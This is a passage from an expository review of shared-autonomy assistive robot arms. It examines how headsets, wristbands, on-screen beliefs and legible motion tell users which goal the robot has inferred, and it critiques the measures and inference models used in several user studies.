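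Mullen and colleagues describe no pause while the arm waits for the user's answer, and the compromise movement would carry the cup towards the gap between the shelves. The arm in *SPIRIT* (Lee, Balachandran and colleagues, 2026) instead stops helping. It hangs from a flying platform and works on industrial pipes and valves, while a distant operator guides it with a second arm that pushes back against their hand. The robot has half the control when its estimate of where things are is reliable, and none when the estimate becomes too uncertain. This is an indirect mode change, so the headset displays both the robot's share of control and its confidence, and the operator can change the share with a foot pedal. The operator can also feel the guiding force disappear, although, as de Winter argued about steering wheels, someone who was already following the guidance would feel little force to begin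 with.

### Ten people and a moving target

Mullen and colleagues tested the system with ten people from the Virginia Tech community, whose average age was 24. Participants steered a robot arm with a joystick while playing a computer game that gave them points for keeping the mouse on a moving target. The screen was at right angles to the robot, so they couldn't watch both at once.

Each participant tried four kinds of feedback, in varying order: the headset alone, the wristband alone, both together, and a display on the game screen. The display gave passive feedback by showing the robot's belief in each goal, and active feedback by printing a message when the robot reached a critical state.

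Participants did four tasks with each kind of feedback. In one, they taught the robot where to put a cup and whether to stand it upright or lay it on its side, which gave the robot eight candidate goals. In another, the robot carried a strawberry towards an obstacle and could go through it, over it or round either side. The other two tasks involved putting a bottle of glue on a shelf.

Mullen and colleagues had expected the headset to reduce steering time because people would see when the robot had correctly inferred their goal. Across all tasks, steering time with the headset did not differ significantly from steering time with the screen (p = .55) or the wristband (p = .93), and the headset shortened steering only in the obstacle task. This is probably because people had to look at the robot to benefit from the headset, and they lost points for looking at it.

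People scored significantly higher in the game with the wristband, with or without the headset, than with the screen or the headset alone (p < .01). A squeeze on the wrist worked better than the screen even though the screen's message about critical states appeared right where people were looking. Adding the headset to the wristband didn't change the score significantly (p = .65), but the combination gave the shortest steering time and the highest teaching efficiency (p < .01), and people preferred it.

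Teaching efficiency is the robot's final belief in the right goal divided by the time the person spent steering. The measure is awkward because it can favor shorter steering that leaves the robot less sure of the right goal. Someone who steers for ten seconds and leaves the robot at 0.9 scores 0.09, while someone who steers for five seconds and leaves it at 0.6 scores 0.12, even though the robot in the second case might still go to the wrong place. The improvement in efficiency therefore partly counts the improvement in steering time a second time. Mullen and colleagues don't report how often the robot ended up with the wrong goal.

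They acknowledge that several participants found the headset uncomfortable, which may have hurt its results. Since the screen did about as well as the headset, they suggest that a screen and a wristband together might do as well as their full system, provided the user can see the screen while working with the arm.

The wristband result agrees with an older aviation experiment, reported in Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000). Sarter and Aaron Sklar put 21 flight instructors in a simulator and announced changes in the automation by a visual signal, a vibration on the wrist, or both. Those with only the visual signal noticed 83 per cent of the changes, while the others noticed nearly all and reacted faster, in one case after about two seconds instead of five. But pilots sometimes missed a vibration when they were using that arm on the controls.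 Someone using a robot arm might do better wearing the band on the arm that isn't holding the joystick, if they can feel it there. Some people with spinal cord injuries have little sensation in either wrist.

When people teach a robot by moving its arm by hand, the signal can go on the robot itself. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* tested this, and people corrected the robot faster than when they had to keep looking away at a screen.

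### The robot that forgets

Both glue tasks began with the robot carrying the bottle towards the shelves, but in the Forgetting task, the robot lost what it had learned about the goal halfway through. The participant did nothing to cause this. Someone who steered until the robot had inferred the right place and then went back to the game would have been right about the robot's goal at that moment but wrong a few seconds later. A Boeing 737 crew was in much the same position when another aircraft's wake knocked their autopilot out of the mode that was steering the turn.

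How soon the wristband reports a loss of confidence depends on where the arm is. In the shelf example, if the belief drops from 0.9 back to 0.5 when the hand is 48 centimetres away, C is only 8 and the band does nothing until the hand has moved another 25 centimetres. The band signals only when the robot needs help, even if its belief changed earlier. A user who wants fewer interruptions may prefer that, but until the band signals, they are wrong about how confident the robot is. The headset would show the faded path again at once, though the user would have to be looking to see it.

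The comparison with the cockpit is imperfect because an autopilot usually changes from one definite mode to another, whereas the forgetful robot became uncertain, which is what the wristband detects. If the robot's belief had jumped to 0.9 for the wrong shelf, C would have stayed at about 5 near the shelves, and the band would have stayed still while the arm delivered the glue to the wrong place. The formula uses the robot's own belief, so it can't detect when that belief is confident but wrong. The wristband might even make such errors harder to catch if users come to take its silence as a sign that all is well.

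Mullen and colleagues report only combined results for the four tasks, so it isn't clear how many people noticed that the robot had forgotten, or how long they took. Their study included no task in which the robot became confidently wrong.

### What a call costs

Mullen and colleagues also don't report how often the band squeezed or how many of the calls were unnecessary. The ten participants did short tasks, so they had little time to get tired of the calls. Other studies give some idea of what happens when a machine calls too often.

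In Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, ten people looked after three simulated robots that were threading rings onto pegs, while playing a card game that involved finding matching pairs. They left the game whenever a robot called for help. The researchers compared three rules for when a robot should call:

| Average number of calls | Pairs found | Rings threaded |
|---|---|---|
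| 22.1 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| 10.0 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| 7.9 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

Results on both jobs were better when there were fewer calls, and Hoque and colleagues think the frequent switching under the most demanding rule frustrated people. But the number of calls can't fully explain the results, because the bottom two rows differ by only about two calls but by twelve pairs. The best rule called when the situation was unfamiliar or when the robot was likely to fail, and people's help seems to have been more useful at those moments.

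Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the user as the number of calls multiplied by the time each one takes, including the time to switch attention there and back. If switching takes four seconds, ten calls with two seconds of help each take a minute, while four calls with five seconds of help each take 36 seconds, although both give the robot 20 seconds of help. Users also say how often they are willing to be interrupted. If a user says 1 per cent of the time, the computer sets the threshold at a level that only 1 per cent of past situations exceeded. An assistive arm could set the wristband's threshold in the same way, so that the user, rather than an engineer, would choose it.

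People may also think less of a robot that interrupts them, even when the interruption does little harm. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023), 30 students walked to one of four stations while remembering ten words. A robot asked where they were going so that it could bring the right pen. They remembered about seven and a half words whether or not it asked, but rated it significantly less helpful when it did. The lower rating may reflect the set-up more than the questions, because a hidden operator made sure that the robot always brought the right pen, so the students could see no benefit from answering. They found the open question "What station are you going to?" significantly more distracting than no question, but not the yes-or-no questions, which is encouraging for a wristband that only asks for up or down.

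Unnecessary calls can also reduce the user's trust in the robot. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, a 2022 study of cars that ask the driver to take over, cites earlier evidence that both false alarms and missed alarms reduce trust in automation. Changing the threshold for calling the user reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

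The people most likely to use an assistive arm may find calls more tiring than students do. In *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024), 14 people with mobility limitations and three occupational therapists simulating such limitations answered a feeding robot's questions online, in some rounds while adding numbers or transcribing a video. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the workload at 0.40 on average, compared with 0.36 for 89 people without limitations. The difference was small but statistically significant.

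Banerjee and colleagues then built a robot that asks the user how to pick up a piece of food only when the risk of choosing badly outweighs the predicted effort of answering. In a test with 19 people, it mostly asked about banana slices, which are soft and slip off the fork, and handled carrot and melon by itself. It succeeded 26 per cent more often than a robot that never asked, and it raised people's workload by 47 per cent less than one that always did. The only participant with a severe mobility limitation, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, found all three robots undemanding. The researchers suggest that this person was used to asking for help every day, so a few questions from a robot added little burden.

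## How a displayed belief changes what users do and what the robot should infer

The headsets, screens and wristbands in the previous cases changed what the user knew without changing how the robot inferred the goal. But seeing the robot's guess gives a user new reasons to push or stop pushing. The robot infers the goal from those pushes, so adding a display may also change what it should conclude from them.

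Roboticists had already noticed that assistance changes how people steer. Javdani and colleagues state that their method assumes users don't change their goals or actions because of the assistance. In *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy*, Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa pointed out that engineers learn their models of users as if no assistance were present, although people seem to behave differently with it. Joshua Hoegerman and three colleagues at Virginia Tech address the same problem for displays in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*. They measured how a display changed people's input, then rewrote the robot's model of the user to match.

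### Less input when the belief is on screen

Twenty-five anonymous people watched an online animation of a robot arm, seen from above, starting to move among three coloured objects. Their goal was the green square, and they chose whether to command the arm towards it or let it carry on. In half of the ten trials, the page showed percentages, such as 50, 35 and 15, for the robot's belief that each object was the goal. People were significantly more likely to let the arm carry on when they saw the percentages.

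Ten more people steered a real arm to a green cube with a gamepad, in three layouts, with and without the percentages displayed. The robot used Javdani and colleagues' hindsight optimization throughout. Participants gave significantly less input when the percentages were displayed and strongly preferred having them. The evidence on input is weaker than it looks, because the test seems to treat ten people in three layouts as 30 independent comparisons.

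Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people with a display are more likely to let go when the robot has the right goal and more likely to intervene when it has the wrong one. Their statistics don't establish the second part, because they compare input with and without the display but don't separate right inferences from wrong ones. Total input would also fall if people let go more often, including when they shouldn't. Such mistakes might not show up in the trials, because each one ended only when the robot reached the correct goal.

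The claim is still plausible, since it would help explain why Belsare and colleagues' robot had the right goal more often with feedback. But it is also possible that people steered more clearly without intervening more. In his master's thesis, *Inferring the Human's Objective for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hoegerman (2024) acknowledges that he and his colleagues did not extensively explore how a display changes people's behaviour.

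### What a push means to a robot with a display

Hoegerman and colleagues give each command a cost for each goal, where lower is better. Without a display, the cost is

Q(command, g) = change in distance to g + effort

The change in distance is negative when the command brings the hand closer, and the effort is the size of the push. The robot then updates its belief in proportion to exp(−β × Q). With a display, the cost becomes

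Q(command, g) = change in distance to g + b(g) × effort

The only difference is that the displayed belief now multiplies the effort. If someone wants the cup, pushing is a waste of effort when the screen already shows a high probability for it, but worthwhile when the probability is low, because the push can correct the robot. The robot therefore treats continued pushing as evidence against a goal that the screen already shows as likely.

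Suppose the robot's belief is 0.8 for the cup and 0.2 for the tissue, and β is 1. The user makes a push of size 1 that brings the hand 1 unit closer to both. In the old model, the cost is −1 + 1 = 0 for each goal, so the belief in the cup stays at 0.8. In the new model, the cost is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 for the cup and −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 for the tissue:

cup: 0.8 × exp(0.2) = 0.98

tissue: 0.2 × exp(0.8) = 0.45

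These rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. An ambiguous push that told the robot nothing before now makes it less sure of the cup.

The new model is most useful when the screen shows the wrong goal. Suppose the cup and the tissue are 30 degrees apart as seen from the hand, and far enough away that this angle barely changes during a few pushes. A push of size 1 straight at the cup brings the hand 1 unit closer to the cup and 0.87 units closer to the tissue.

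| The user's push | Belief in the cup before | After, old model | After, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally towards both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Straight at the cup | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Straight at the cup | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

In the last row, the screen shows the tissue as the likely goal, but the user wants the cup. The old model would need 11 such pushes to infer that the cup is the goal, while the new one would need only three.

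The middle row is a problem, though, because the robot has the right goal but becomes less confident when the user pushes straight at it. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, this happens whenever the objects are less than about 66 degrees apart. If they are 30 degrees apart and the user keeps pushing straight at the cup, the belief in the cup settles at about 0.57. The robot's own command is a compromise between the goals, so it would point between the two objects until the hand came close enough for the angle to widen.

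A larger β makes this worse. If β were 3, a single ambiguous push would cut the belief in the cup from 0.80 to 0.40 and make the tissue the inferred goal, even though the user had only kept steering towards the cup, which the robot had already identified.

People have good reasons to do that. They may be in a hurry, be steering around a vase, or like being in control, as many of Javdani and colleagues' participants did. They may also not have read the screen. In Belsare and colleagues' cluttered recycling task, 48 per cent of participants preferred a box around the single inferred object, while 16 per cent preferred boxes and confidence scores for every object. One participant said of the fuller display, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." In the simpler shelving task, 52 per cent preferred the fuller display, but it did not improve the robot's accuracy significantly more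 than the single box in either task.

Under the new model, the robot treats every push as a response to the displayed percentages. If the user hasn't looked at them, the robot is wrong about what the user knows, which is the reverse of mode confusion. The user would see only the robot losing confidence for no apparent reason.

### Letting go of the joystick

When the user lets go, the change in distance and the effort are both zero, so the cost is zero for every goal and the belief stays at 0.8. Hoegerman and colleagues describe the robot as confirming its prediction "because the human released control the robot must be correct", but in their published update, letting go provides no evidence about the goal.

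This happens because Hoegerman and colleagues leave out a division. A full noisily rational model divides the score for each command by the total for all the commands the user could have given, but that total is intractable when a joystick can move in any direction by any amount. Suppose instead that the user could only let go or make the ambiguous push. In the new model, someone who wanted the cup would let go with probability 0.45, and someone who wanted the tissue with probability 0.31. Letting go would then raise the belief in the cup from 0.80 to 0.85.

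In another chapter of his thesis, Hoegerman tested the same shortcut, leaving out the division, on robots that learn what people want from demonstrations. In simulation, it was the least accurate of the four methods he compared in all three tasks. Inferring a goal from a joystick is a different problem, so the result doesn't show that the shortcut did harm here, but it is a reason to check whether it did.

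In the published method, letting go affects only the robot's share of control, α. At each update, α rises by a small step while the joystick is still, up to a maximum, and falls by the same step while the user is pushing, down to a minimum. Hoegerman and colleagues intend the robot to take more control when it displays the right goal and the user surrenders control. But the robot can't check whether the goal is right, so the rule depends only on whether the user is pushing. A robot with beliefs of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 across three goals would take over just as quickly as one with a belief of 0.99 in one goal.

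Letting go can mean tiredness, distraction or misplaced trust, as can the idle time in Brooks and Szafir's study. In each case the arm speeds up towards wherever the robot was already heading. As a made-up example, suppose the robot's share of control, α, ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 and changes by 0.01 at each of 50 updates a second. Without input, it would rise from its minimum to its maximum in 1.2 seconds.

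Now the user looks back, sees the arm approaching the cup and pushes towards the tissue. At first their push has only about a tenth of the weight in the blended command, and it takes another 1.2 seconds of pushing to get back to 70 per cent. The gradual change makes the handover smooth, but it gives users the least control when they notice a mistake. The displayed percentages don't show this, because α can change while the belief stays the same.

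How much a robot should infer from a released joystick depends on whether the user is checking the displayed goal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attentive user lets go 70 per cent of the time when the screen shows the right goal and 5 per cent of the time when it shows the wrong one. If the screen shows the cup and the robot puts the probability that the user wants it at 0.80, a release should raise that probability to 0.98. If the same user is tired or looking elsewhere 40 per cent of the time, and always lets go at those times, a release should raise it only to 0.88. If the user trusts the robot too much to check the screen, it should stay at 0.80, because that user is equally likely to let go whether the goal is right or wrong.

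Leaving the belief unchanged is therefore cautious, whether or not Hoegerman and colleagues intended it to be. Raising α is less cautious, because it affects the arm in the same way whatever the user's reason for letting go.

### The kitchen test

Twelve people, two of whom had never worked with a robot, tried the new method on three kitchen tasks. They took the salt or pepper to a plate and back, took a can of soda to a mug and back, and moved a spoon or fork to the right side of a plate. Each person did every task with ordinary assistance alone, with ordinary assistance and a display, and with the new method and a display.

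In all three tasks, participants gave significantly fewer inputs with the new method. They also rated it higher for control, help, predicting their goals and adapting to them. Hoegerman and colleagues report one test of input for each task, but do not say which of the other two versions the new method was compared with. They report no separate test of whether the display alone reduced input this time.

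The new method also changed both the robot's model of the user and the rule for α. Participants may have needed less input because the robot interpreted their pushes better, or because it did more of the work whenever they stopped. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since a robot that takes over when the user lets go should reduce input even if its inference is no better. Testing a fourth version, with the new α rule and the old model of the user, would have separated the two explanations.

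Fewer inputs are a benefit whichever part of the method produced them. But Hoegerman and colleagues don't report how often the robot inferred the right goal in any of the three versions, so we can't confirm from their study that the new model of the user improves inference.

### Later work on interventions and silence

Related research covers robots that work by themselves while a person watches and takes over when necessary. These robots also have to decide what an intervention means, and whether the lack of one means approval.

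Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show the supervisor the robot's predicted path in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*. If the supervisor takes over after seeing the path, the robot learns to prefer the supervisor's action both at that moment and at several later points along the path. This is a reasonable use of a display, because a driver who takes over on seeing a line leading into a truck is objecting to where the line goes. But swerving left may be correct now and wrong two seconds later, so Cai and colleagues limit how far along the path the robot applies the correction. The robot learns these preferences only from interventions, and doesn't treat the supervisor's doing nothing as a preference for what it did.

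In contrast, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that a person who chooses not to intervene is telling the robot that its actions are good enough. Their model of that choice is

P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − value expected from the robot − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and c is the effort of intervening. Suppose the person expects the robot's action to be worse than their own by 1.5. If c is 0.5, they intervene with probability 0.84. If c is 2.5, the probability falls to 0.16, so they will usually stay silent while the robot does something they don't want. People who need an assistive arm are likely to have a high c, so their silence is weaker evidence that they approve.

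The value a person expects from the robot depends on their mental model, and Korkmaz and Bıyık's method learns that mental model along with the task. In principle, this lets a robot allow for someone who stays silent because they misunderstand what it is about to do. In four simulated tasks, the method matched or beat five others. However, the simulated people decided when to intervene using the same model the robot assumed, an advantage the method might not have with real users.

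Real people don't intervene so consistently. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. They could push the arm to correct it whenever they wanted, and they believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. For half of them, the robot was on course to succeed in 75 per cent of 64 trials, and for the other half in 25 per cent.

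People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot and to give unnecessary ones to the better robot, so silence was a less reliable sign of approval with the worse robot. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. Perhaps people grew tired of correcting the worse robot, which was wrong 48 times out of 64, or gave up on it.

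The timing of interventions can mislead a robot too. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience operating robots supervised a simulated one on three tasks. They tended to take over when the robot's progress stalled, and their own action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. If users of assistive arms behave the same way, an arm that hesitates between two objects will get their attention, but one that moves steadily towards the wrong object may not. An arm that speeds up when its user lets go would give them even less reason to step in.

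## Robot motion that reveals the inferred goal

Someone steering the arm is usually watching it and may not read percentages on a screen, so Liu and colleagues dropped the display and used the arm's movement to show which goal the robot has inferred. The user needs no headset or tablet and doesn't have to look away from the task.

The idea comes from research on robots that reach for things near people. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes legible motion, which lets an observer work out the goal, from predictable motion, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict when, for example, a cup and a tissue lie in nearly the same direction. Moving the arm straight to the tissue is predictable, but it looks much like reaching for the cup. Swinging the arm wide of the cup is less predictable but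 shows the goal sooner.

In research on legible motion, the goal is the robot's own. A shared-autonomy robot instead reaches for whatever it has inferred the user wants, so legible motion shows the user the robot's guess about their goal.

### Scoring each movement

Planners for legible motion usually work out a whole path in advance, which is no use when the user may push the joystick at any moment. Liu and colleagues score one small movement at a time. The robot takes the noisily rational model that it uses to interpret the user's commands and applies it to the movements it could make itself:

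legibility = log [P(movement | inferred goal) / P(movement | most confusable rival)]

The most confusable rival is the other goal under which the movement is likeliest. The score is positive if the movement fits the inferred goal better than the rival, close to zero if it fits both equally well, and negative if it fits the rival better. The robot then picks the movement with the highest total:

total = λ × legibility − distance left to the inferred goal

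The weight λ sets how much legibility counts relative to progress. When λ is zero, the robot moves straight toward the goal, as an ordinary shared-autonomy robot does. As λ increases, the arm swings further away from the rival goal.

In this made-up example, the robot has correctly inferred that the goal is the tissue, and the cup is 10 degrees to the left of it as seen from the hand. Both objects are far enough away that this angle barely changes over ten movements. Each movement covers 1 unit, and β, the constant in the user model, is 1. The last column gives the belief of a viewer who starts undecided and interprets the arm's movements using the same model.

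| λ | Angle away from the direct line | Progress per movement | Viewer's belief in the tissue after ten movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 10° | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 39° | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 56° | 0.55 | 0.82 |

A little exaggeration barely slows the approach, because turning 10 degrees from the direct line reduces progress by only about 1 per cent. Raising λ from 5 to 10 adds little clarity and slows the approach a lot. The real robot may turn less than this, since it considers only directions within a cone around the direct line. The effect of λ also depends on β, which multiplies the legibility score, so doubling β widens the arm's swing as much as doubling λ.

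The last column assumes that people interpret movements as the model predicts, which stops being true when the movement gets strange enough. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa found that a computer maximising a similar score could keep bending a path further from what a viewer would expect. They showed 297 people videos of a dot heading for one of two goals, and each person stopped the video when they felt sure which goal it was. Legibility rose at first as the path became more exaggerated, then levelled off.

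In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were more confident and more often right with moderate exaggeration than with none or with the most extreme exaggeration, which made people more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far the path may stray from the expected one. The cone also limits Liu and colleagues' robot, though they don't say how wide the cone is.

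### How much the robot steers

Legible movement is only visible if the robot has enough control to carry it out. In terms of α, the robot's share, Liu and colleagues' rule is

α = 0.4 + 0.4 × confidence × closeness

Confidence is 0 when the belief in the inferred goal is 0.6 or less, and rises to 1 as the belief rises to 1. Closeness is 0 when the hand is more than 80 per cent of the workspace's diagonal from the goal, and 1 when it is within 10 per cent. With a belief of 0.9 and the hand a third of the diagonal from the goal, confidence is 0.75 and closeness is 0.67, so the robot's share is 0.6.

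Liu and colleagues describe the low-confidence setting as "preserving full user control", but it gives the user only 60 per cent of the weight. The robot's confidence changes its share of the weight but not how it moves to signal its goal. The legibility score uses only the identity of the inferred goal, so the robot swings away from the rival goal just as widely at a belief of 0.51 as at 0.99.

The changing share is meant to tell the user how confident the robot is. That seems optimistic, since most of Collier and colleagues' participants could not tell apart two reaches in which the robot's share differed by 0.1. The share doesn't change between beliefs of 0.51 and 0.6. In Mullen and colleagues' terms, the arm shows its intent well but its inference badly. A user who sees a clear swing towards the tissue and lets go may be handing full control to a robot that is almost undecided.

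### A pause halfway

Liu and colleagues first tested the method with 20 people, who used a game controller to steer a circle across a screen to one of two objects. From the starting point, the directions to the objects differed by only about 2 degrees. Each participant did 15 trials, with λ set to 0, 5 or 10 in random order. The program paused halfway through each trial, and participants said whether the robot had understood their intention and which goal it had inferred. They then did one more trial at each setting and rated it from 1 to 10.

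| λ | "Yes, it understood me" | Named the inferred goal correctly | Intuitiveness | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

In most trials with ordinary help, participants thought the robot had misunderstood them. Both legible settings scored significantly better than ordinary help on both questions and didn't differ significantly from each other. Participants also pushed the stick significantly less with legible motion.

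This is one of the most direct tests of mode awareness for a robot that infers goals, because it compares what people believed with what the robot had inferred. But a "yes" answer shows only what the participant thought, and Liu and colleagues don't report how often the robot had inferred the right goal.

With only two goals, someone who says that the robot has misunderstood them should name the other goal as the robot's. If participants were consistent, they named their own goal in 38 of the 100 ordinary trials. If the robot had always been right, only those 38 answers would have been correct, but 54 were. So either the robot inferred the wrong goal in at least 16 trials, or many of those who said "no" were unsure and guessed.

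If the robot did make mistakes with ordinary help, part of the rise from 54 to 96 per cent may have come from better inference, because a participant who sees the circle swing the wrong way can correct it before the pause. That would be a different benefit from being able to tell which goal the robot has inferred.

Some participants rated the strongest setting as highly intuitive but gave it lower scores for collaboration because they found the robot too assertive. They preferred λ = 5, even though it was slightly less clear. On average, raising λ from 5 to 10 made the robot more intuitive but no better to work with. Dragan and Srinivasa found a similar limit, but their viewers got confused, whereas these participants understood the robot and disliked its assertiveness.

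### On a real arm

Fifteen people then used a game controller to steer a six-jointed robot arm towards one of two small boxes, 8 centimetres apart and in nearly the same direction from the starting point. Each person reached five times with ordinary help and five times with legible help, in random order, without knowing which was which. Liu and colleagues set λ to 1, far below the 5 and 10 they had used on the screen.

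With legible motion, average ratings for intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25 out of 10, and for collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. Control effort fell by 27 per cent. A reach took 12 per cent longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, and the published statistics imply that all 15 people were slower on average.

Liu and colleagues define control effort as the average size of the user's input at each moment, so a longer reach can have a lower average and still take a similar amount of work. Combining the 27 per cent fall in control effort with the 12 per cent longer reach gives a fall of about 18 per cent in total input.

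They argue that this trade-off is good for people with motor impairments, who would rather save effort than save a second. That may be right, but they don't report that any participant had a motor impairment, and they didn't ask participants whether saving effort was worth the extra second.

They also didn't pause the arm to ask participants which goal it had inferred, because stopping it mid-movement could be unsafe. The only evidence that people can tell the goal from the motion therefore comes from the circle on the screen, at much stronger settings. On the arm, the ratings and the lower effort suggest that people understood more, but a participant could find the arm intuitive and still be wrong about where it was heading.

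Across the arm trials, ratings for intuitiveness and collaboration had a correlation of 0.93. This correlation can't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that feeling understood is "the primary driver of collaborative experience". The same person gave both ratings right after the same reach, so anything they liked about the reach could have raised both. Legible motion also raised both averages, which alone would produce a correlation when trials from the two conditions are pooled. In the on-screen trials, the correlation was only 0.66, and the strongest setting raised intuitiveness without improving collaboration, which is hard to explain if intuitiveness drives collaboration.

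### Why knowing the goal was enough here

In Brooks and Szafir's headset study, people who saw only the inferred goal did not let go significantly more often than people who saw nothing. Liu and colleagues' participants also learned only the goal, but they reduced their input. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrasting results.

The most likely explanation is the layout. Brooks and Szafir spread their objects out, so users could often tell the goal from the arm's direction but were unsure of its route. Liu and colleagues placed two objects in almost the same direction, with a simple reach to either, so once participants knew the goal, little else was uncertain.

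*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) fits this explanation. In the study, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway while a wheeled robot came towards them. The robot's motion emphasised either its destination or the side it planned to pass on. People walked more smoothly when it showed the side, particularly when the robot kept updating its choice, and found it more competent and less demanding. People in a corridor can already see where the robot is going, but they need to know how it will get past them. In all three studies, people were helped by information they couldn't already work out.

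The arms also behaved differently when the user let go. Liu and colleagues' arm took over completely, so the user lost nothing by releasing the stick. Brooks and Szafir's arm kept almost all its speed with the strongest help, but only half with the medium help and a quarter with the weakest. At those two settings, letting go slowed the grasp even for someone who fully trusted the robot.

The pauses may also have affected the results. On the screen, Liu and colleagues measured effort in the same trials in which participants had to say, 15 times, what the robot had inferred. People who expect the question probably watch the robot's motion more closely than they would at home. Effort fell by 47 per cent on the screen and by 27 per cent on the arm, where nobody interrupted participants. The pauses may explain only some of this gap, because the arm differed in other ways, including its much lower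 λ.

Brooks and Szafir's groups may have been too small to show a benefit from the sphere alone. The sphere would probably have done well on Liu and colleagues' question, since it marks the inferred goal directly.

Neither team compared legible motion with a display. Belsare and colleagues, writing in the same month as Liu and colleagues, argue that motion alone may not reveal what a robot has inferred. The 54 per cent result supports this for ordinary motion. But they added a tablet and headphones without changing the arm's movement, so their study doesn't show whether a display works better than motion designed to be clear. One obvious advantage of a display is that the arm can take the shortest route.

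### Crowded tables and awkward seats

Moving away from a rival works when there is one rival. If a cup is 10 degrees to the left of the tissue and a pair of glasses is 10 degrees to the right, swinging away from the cup moves the arm towards the glasses, which become the most confusable rival. The best score then comes from going straight at the tissue, whatever the value of λ. The method doesn't help with objects that sit between rivals, which could be most of the objects on a crowded table. Changing direction also can't help when one object is directly behind another.

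Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two targets, which matters because a robot's goal can be harder to infer on a crowded table. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a humanoid robot reached for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 objects bunched together, and stopped partway. Forty people ranked their guesses about which object it was reaching for. Their guesses were significantly further from the right object on the crowded table, with both motion planners the team tried.

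One planner steered wide of other objects. It revealed the robot's goal no better than an established planner with five objects, but significantly better with 20, so results on a tidy table didn't predict results on a crowded one. Even with the better planner, people were unsure of the goal after the first part of the movement, when a user would most like to know it. Many also found sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother, straighter motion, so some people might dislike wide swings in a real kitchen.

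The user also has to be able to see the swing. Someone looking down at a screen sees every sideways movement, but someone with a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair sits beside it and looks along part of its path, so a swing towards or away from them is much harder to notice. Goyal and colleagues mention planners that keep the expressive part of a movement within a person's view, and an assistive arm would probably need such a planner.

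In a second hallway study by Goyal and colleagues, legible motion helped 45 distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot didn't consistently improve. People walking towards a robot still have to watch it to some extent, so this result may not apply to a user who has let go of the joystick to watch television.

### A clear movement towards the wrong object

Liu and colleagues say that legible motion could make a robot's confident mistakes both more obvious and harder to ignore, though they did not test such mistakes. Users need to notice these mistakes sooner, but legible motion can also make the arm harder to pull back.

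Suppose the user wants the tissue, but the robot has a belief of 0.9 in the cup and a 0.6 share of control. The user notices and pushes sideways to the right, away from the cup, at full speed. With ordinary help, the robot heads straight for the cup, 10 degrees to the left. Its sideways pull is weak, so the hand moves right at about 0.3 of full speed. With λ at 5, the robot swings a further 39 degrees to the left, and the hand drifts slightly left despite the user's push until the pushes have lowered the robot's belief in the cup. With λ at 1, the setting used on the arm, the hand would move right at about 0.2 of full speed, so a modest amount of legibility takes much less control away from the user.

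Noticing a robot's mistake sooner doesn't always lead people to correct it sooner. Wang and colleagues studied people supervising an arm that placed shapes in holes. The arm's motion was direct for some participants, legible for others, and deliberately misleading for the rest. The researchers expected legible motion to bring earlier and more accurate corrections, but found no evidence of either. With the more reliable robot, people stepped in with 16 per cent of the path left when the motion was legible and 14 per cent when it was direct. With the less reliable one, they waited until about 4 per cent was left for both kinds of motion.

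The study had only ten people in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Participants also lost little by waiting, because the arm gave way whenever they pushed it. On Liu and colleagues' arm, the robot's share of control grows as the hand nears the inferred goal, so a user who waits to be sure has less control by the time they act.

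## When the user's goal is not among those the robot considers

Screens, wristbands and legible motion can all show a user which goal the robot has inferred from its list. If the user's goal isn't on that list, these signals can be accurate while the arm still assists towards the wrong goal.

### Confident with the wrong list

Suppose the user wants a spoon, but the robot's list holds only a cup and a tissue, each with a belief of 0.5. Every command the user gives has a probability of 0.02 if the goal is the cup and 0.01 if it is the tissue. After three commands, Bayes' rule gives

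cup: 0.5 × 0.02³ = 0.000004

tissue: 0.5 × 0.01³ = 0.0000005

Both numbers are tiny because neither goal explains what the user is doing. But the robot rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.89 for the cup and 0.11 for the tissue. If the probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.3, the commands would have fitted the cup 30 times better, and the robot's belief in the cup would still have been 0.89.

If the joystick can give 20 different commands, someone pushing it at random would give each one with a probability of 0.05. Random pushing therefore explains this user's commands better than either goal does.

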